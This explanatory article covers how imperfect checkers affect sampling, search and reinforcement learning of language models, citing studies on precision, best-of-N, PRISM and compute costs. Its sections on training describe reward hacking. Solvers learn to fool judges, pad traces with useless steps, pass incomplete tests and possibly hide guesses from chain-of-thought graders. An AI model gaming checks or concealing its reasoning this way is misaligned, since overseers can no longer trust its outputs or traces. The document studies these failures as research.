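Developers measure a checker's acceptance rates on a fixed set of solutions, but its mistakes can affect results more than those rates suggest when developers use its verdicts to select answers or train models. Sampling until the checker accepts a solution gives the solver repeated chances to produce a wrong one that passes. Training on the verdicts makes the kinds of solution that the checker accepts more common.

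### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose a solver is right 5% of the time on a hard problem, and its checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, the checker accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 45/140, or about 32%. A system that samples until the checker accepts a solution needs about seven attempts on average, and about two thirds of the answers it returns are wrong.

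More sampling can't improve on this, because every accepted solution comes from the same mix of 45 correct ones to 95 wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a system that draws N solutions and returns one of the accepted ones at random:

chance of returning a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the share of all solutions that the checker accepts, 14% in the example. The part in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one solution, and it can't exceed 1:

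| Solutions sampled | At least one is correct | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% | 65% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 68% | under 0.1% |

With 50 samples, the solver has almost certainly found a correct solution, but the system returns a correct solution less than a third of the time. Only a better checker can raise the limit. To reach 90% precision with this solver, the checker would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong solutions instead of 10%.

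Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on short programming tasks. They used each task's original unit tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of sampling would let them match GPT-4o.

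They also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts. This happens even though each attempt is independent, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver above is right 80% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half. With one attempt per problem, precision is 87%, because most accepted solutions come from the easy half. If the system keeps sampling until it has an accepted solution for every problem, half of its answers are to hard problems, and precision falls to 65%, even though the checker's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions stay the same.

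Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct answer a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing were free. With a small penalty, the best limit was much higher for some models. In the 5% example, any penalty above about 0.47 makes it better to return nothing. The experiments covered only code, with human-written tests.

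A checker's false acceptance rate also depends on the solver. Iyengar found that the original tests for one of these sets accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's accepted programs can still be more reliable, because it writes fewer wrong ones. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, and the tests passed every correct program, about 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be correct, compared with about 88% of Vicuna-7B's.

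### Choosing the highest score

As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N selection approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores, which can be lower than the checker's average performance suggests. Suppose one solution in 100 is wrong but the checker scores it above all the others. Best-of-N would select such a solution about 4% of the time with 4 samples and about 63% of the time with 100.

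Real scorers can have this weakness. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a solver wrote 32 solutions to each problem of the 2025 AIME. Taking the solution with the highest score gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, while a majority vote with no checker was right 66.6% of the time. A vote weighted by the scores was right 68.8% of the time. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so one wrong solution with a high score rarely wins.

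Selection can also raise a checker's approval rate much more than it improves the work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. Choosing the solution it rated best, instead of a random one, raised the share of chosen programs it approved from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

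### PRISM: step scores that guide a search

PRISM, an algorithm published in March 2026, uses step scores to decide which solutions to keep working on, as well as which answer to return. It works as follows:

1. A model writes ten traces for a problem.
2. A checker examines the steps of each trace and gives the trace a score between 0 and 1.
3. If a few traces have most of the total score, the system copies the high-scoring ones and drops the low-scoring ones. Copies of one trace can fill at most 30% of the places.
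4. The model revises each trace using the checker's feedback. The system always keeps a revision that scores higher. It keeps a lower-scoring one with a probability that depends on the size of the drop, for example 42% if the score halves.
5. After five rounds of steps 2 to 4, the system adds up the scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

With gpt-oss-20b as both solver and checker, PRISM answered 90.0% of the 2025 AIME problems correctly, compared with 76.7% for a majority vote among the ten starting traces. It scored 75.4% against 58.9% on HMMT, another competition, and 71.4% against 65.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

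The gain came from the rounds of revision. Using the scores only to choose among the ten starting traces gave 77.8%, 59.7% and 64.7%, about the same as a majority vote. But with the revisions, PRISM used about eight times as much compute as the vote, which had only ten solutions, so some of the gain may come from the extra compute. A rival method that repeatedly merges traces without using step scores reached 77.8% on HMMT with less compute than PRISM.

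Without the limit on copies, a single trace's copies would have filled the whole population about 28% of the time on AIME. If the checker had overrated that trace, all later revisions would have started from the same mistake.

### Training on verdicts

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the solver writes a group of solutions to a problem and each one receives a reward. Training then makes the text of solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the usual formula for the strength of this push:

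push = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the solver writes eight solutions and the checker accepts two of them, one correct and one wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for both accepted solutions and −0.58 for the other six. Training therefore reinforces the wrong solution as much as the correct one. If the solver can produce wrong solutions of that kind more easily than correct ones, it will earn more reward by producing them more often.

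An *outcome reward* comes from an outcome check. With a reliable answer key, only right answers earn it, even if the reasoning behind them is faulty. A *step reward* comes from step checks, so it can also penalise faulty reasoning. But judging a step usually takes a model, and the solver can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

The way a developer combines step scores can also make a high reward easy to earn. If sound steps score 1 and errors score 0, a trace with three sound steps and one fatal error averages 0.75. Adding six true but useless steps raises the average to 0.90 without fixing the error. Training reinforces whatever text earned the reward, so a solver can learn to add such steps without intending to deceive.

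### More convincing, not more correct

Zhou measured this effect with *self-play*, in which a model learns from its own judgements. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, then judged its answers. The judge received the question and the answer, so this was an outcome check. Training made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. A program compared the final answers with a key that neither the model nor its judge saw.

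After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers to the test problems, up from 72%, but the share of all answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a run for which Zhou published the acceptance rates, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but after training it accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. Precision therefore fell from about 28% to 21%, and almost all of the checker gain disappeared.

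A control experiment links the effect to the judge. Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's overestimate stayed the same, and accuracy rose by about three points.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. Zhou had models from three families judge them and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. This panel's false acceptance rate rose from 44% to 55% in one run and averaged 65% after training across three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, its false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. Training against several judges can therefore teach a solver to make mistakes that all of them miss.

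These results come from conditions that favoured the effect. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The judge's approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap can reach 80 points at 20% accuracy but only 10 points at 90%. When the model could reason normally and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. With another model, Gemma 3 12B, approval rose without better accuracy in three of five runs.

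Zhou also found an effective remedy for such problems, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. On a smaller test set, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. When the training reward came from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the solver's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the false rise in approval, but the solver's accuracy still did not improve.

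The remedy had an advantage, however, because the judge was allowed to work through the problems and so could solve 93% of them, while the solver was limited to short answers. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most reports and open-ended tasks.

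### Retraining the checker and using tests

If a checker doesn't change, the solver can keep exploiting the same mistakes it makes. Developers can label the solver's latest solutions and retrain the checker on them, as DeepSeek did while training DeepSeekMath-V2. This works only if people or better checks can still recognise the new errors, and each update corrects only the errors already found.

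*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a way to look for such errors. One model, the prover, earns a reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The checker trains on both kinds of solution, including the errors written to fool it. The aim is a prover whose correct solutions are easy to check and a checker that the sneaky role can no longer fool.

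A checker that withstands these attacks may still fail against others. The paper compares checkers by how well they handle a variety of attacks, a measurement that, according to the paper, improves as the attacks become more comprehensive. DeepSeekMath-V2, a year later, rewarded no role for deception. Its second checker guards against false alarms, whereas the earlier paper's sneaky role targets missed errors.

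Executable evidence gives the solver less to exploit, because a program's behaviour doesn't depend on how convincing the solver sounds. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model invents programming problems with formal specifications and writes solutions to them. Verus, a formal verification tool, checks each solution, and only those that pass become training data. Experiments that removed parts of the system showed that this check was important to its performance.

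Incomplete tests and specifications can accept wrong programs, such as the earlier sorting program that always returns an empty list. A solver trained on such a specification could earn the full reward with that program. Stroebl and colleagues raise the same concern about using unit tests to choose training examples. Wrong programs that pass are then used as correct examples, and the model may learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

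### Rewarding traces that look good

Training on a checker's verdicts can also make traces less informative. In the cube-folding puzzle described earlier, the model's private reasoning showed that its answer was a guess. If a grader took away reward for guesses that appear in the trace, the model could start doing the analysis, or it could keep guessing and stop writing that down. Either change would satisfy the grader, but if the model hid its guesses, the trace would no longer show readers that the answer is unreliable.

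As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is not to show automated graders a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that graders accidentally had access to it during some of the training of recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The absence of clear damage after accidental exposure is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer rewarded good-looking reasoning throughout training.

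This practice seems to rule out step rewards, because they score the reasoning. But a developer can score an argument that the solver delivers as its answer, such as a written proof, and leave the private reasoning unscored. The proof then has to be a sound argument, while the private reasoning can still reveal how the solver found it. The separation may be incomplete, because the same model writes both texts and may carry habits from one into the other.

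### Another solution or another check?

A system can use extra computation to generate more solutions or to check them better. More solutions help if the solver has probably not found a correct one yet, while better checks help if it has found one but the system may not choose it. In the 5% example, going from 20 to 50 samples raises the chance of returning a correct answer by less than two points. If the system instead adds a second checker with the same acceptance rates and independent errors, and requires both to approve, it accepts 81% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. This raises precision from 32% to 81%, and with 50 samples the system returns a correct answer 75% of the time. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, precision stays at 32%.

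Comparisons that count only the number of solutions make checking look cheaper than it is. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the total cost instead. If a system writes S solutions, checks each one V times, and each check is λ times as long as a solution, then

cost = S × (1 + λV)

One setting used 32 checks per solution, each up to twice as long as the solution. Generating and checking eight solutions then took as much computing as generating 520 unchecked ones. At small computing budgets, a majority vote over unchecked solutions beat written checks. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, checking needed eight times as much computing to match the best result from voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking needed four times as much computing to match voting and 16 times as much to beat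 it by 2.5%.

Checking was more useful on harder problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. A checker trained for the task needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues estimate that as compute increases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. By their formula, a model with ten times the compute should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions, with 2.5 times as many checks of each.

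The balance is different for a checker that gives only a score. Montgomery and colleagues found that scoring 32 solutions with a small model added 2% to the compute used to write them, while one written check of each by a large model added more than 150%. The score-based methods gave better results up to a compute budget of about 35 solutions. Above that, extra solutions helped little, and two written checks per solution worked better. Combining a low-compute score with a vote is therefore a sensible default when answers can be compared, though the tests used models from early 2025.

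Extra checks can also be wasted on errors that most checkers miss. Iyengar reanalysed published verdicts from eight model judges, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On GPQA, the vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 solutions per problem and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

The difference lies in how many judges accepted each wrong answer. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so repeated calls mostly confirmed the mistake. Extra calls lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, the factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for correct ones. On GPQA, using nine calls lowered the acceptance rate of wrong answers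 and raised that of correct ones.

Checking can lower the success rate when the system has only one solution. A software-repair agent's single attempt fixed the problem 32.5% of the time. Rejecting attempts that the checker scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some rejected repairs were correct and there was no other attempt to use. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more. Rejecting some single attempts may still be right if a wrong repair does more harm than no repair.

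Systems can also vary the amount of checking within a task. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports 51.8% accuracy with 54 checker calls on selected steps, compared with 45.0% with 64 calls when the checker examined everything. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trains a model to choose how deeply to check each answer to a financial question, using the recorded resource use and accuracy of several levels of checking.

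Iyengar's own method uses a small trial on problems with known answers to choose the number of solutions, the models and the amount of checking. On new problems, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The trial needs reliable labels, and developers must repeat it when they change the solver, because a new solver makes different mistakes and the checker may accept more of them.
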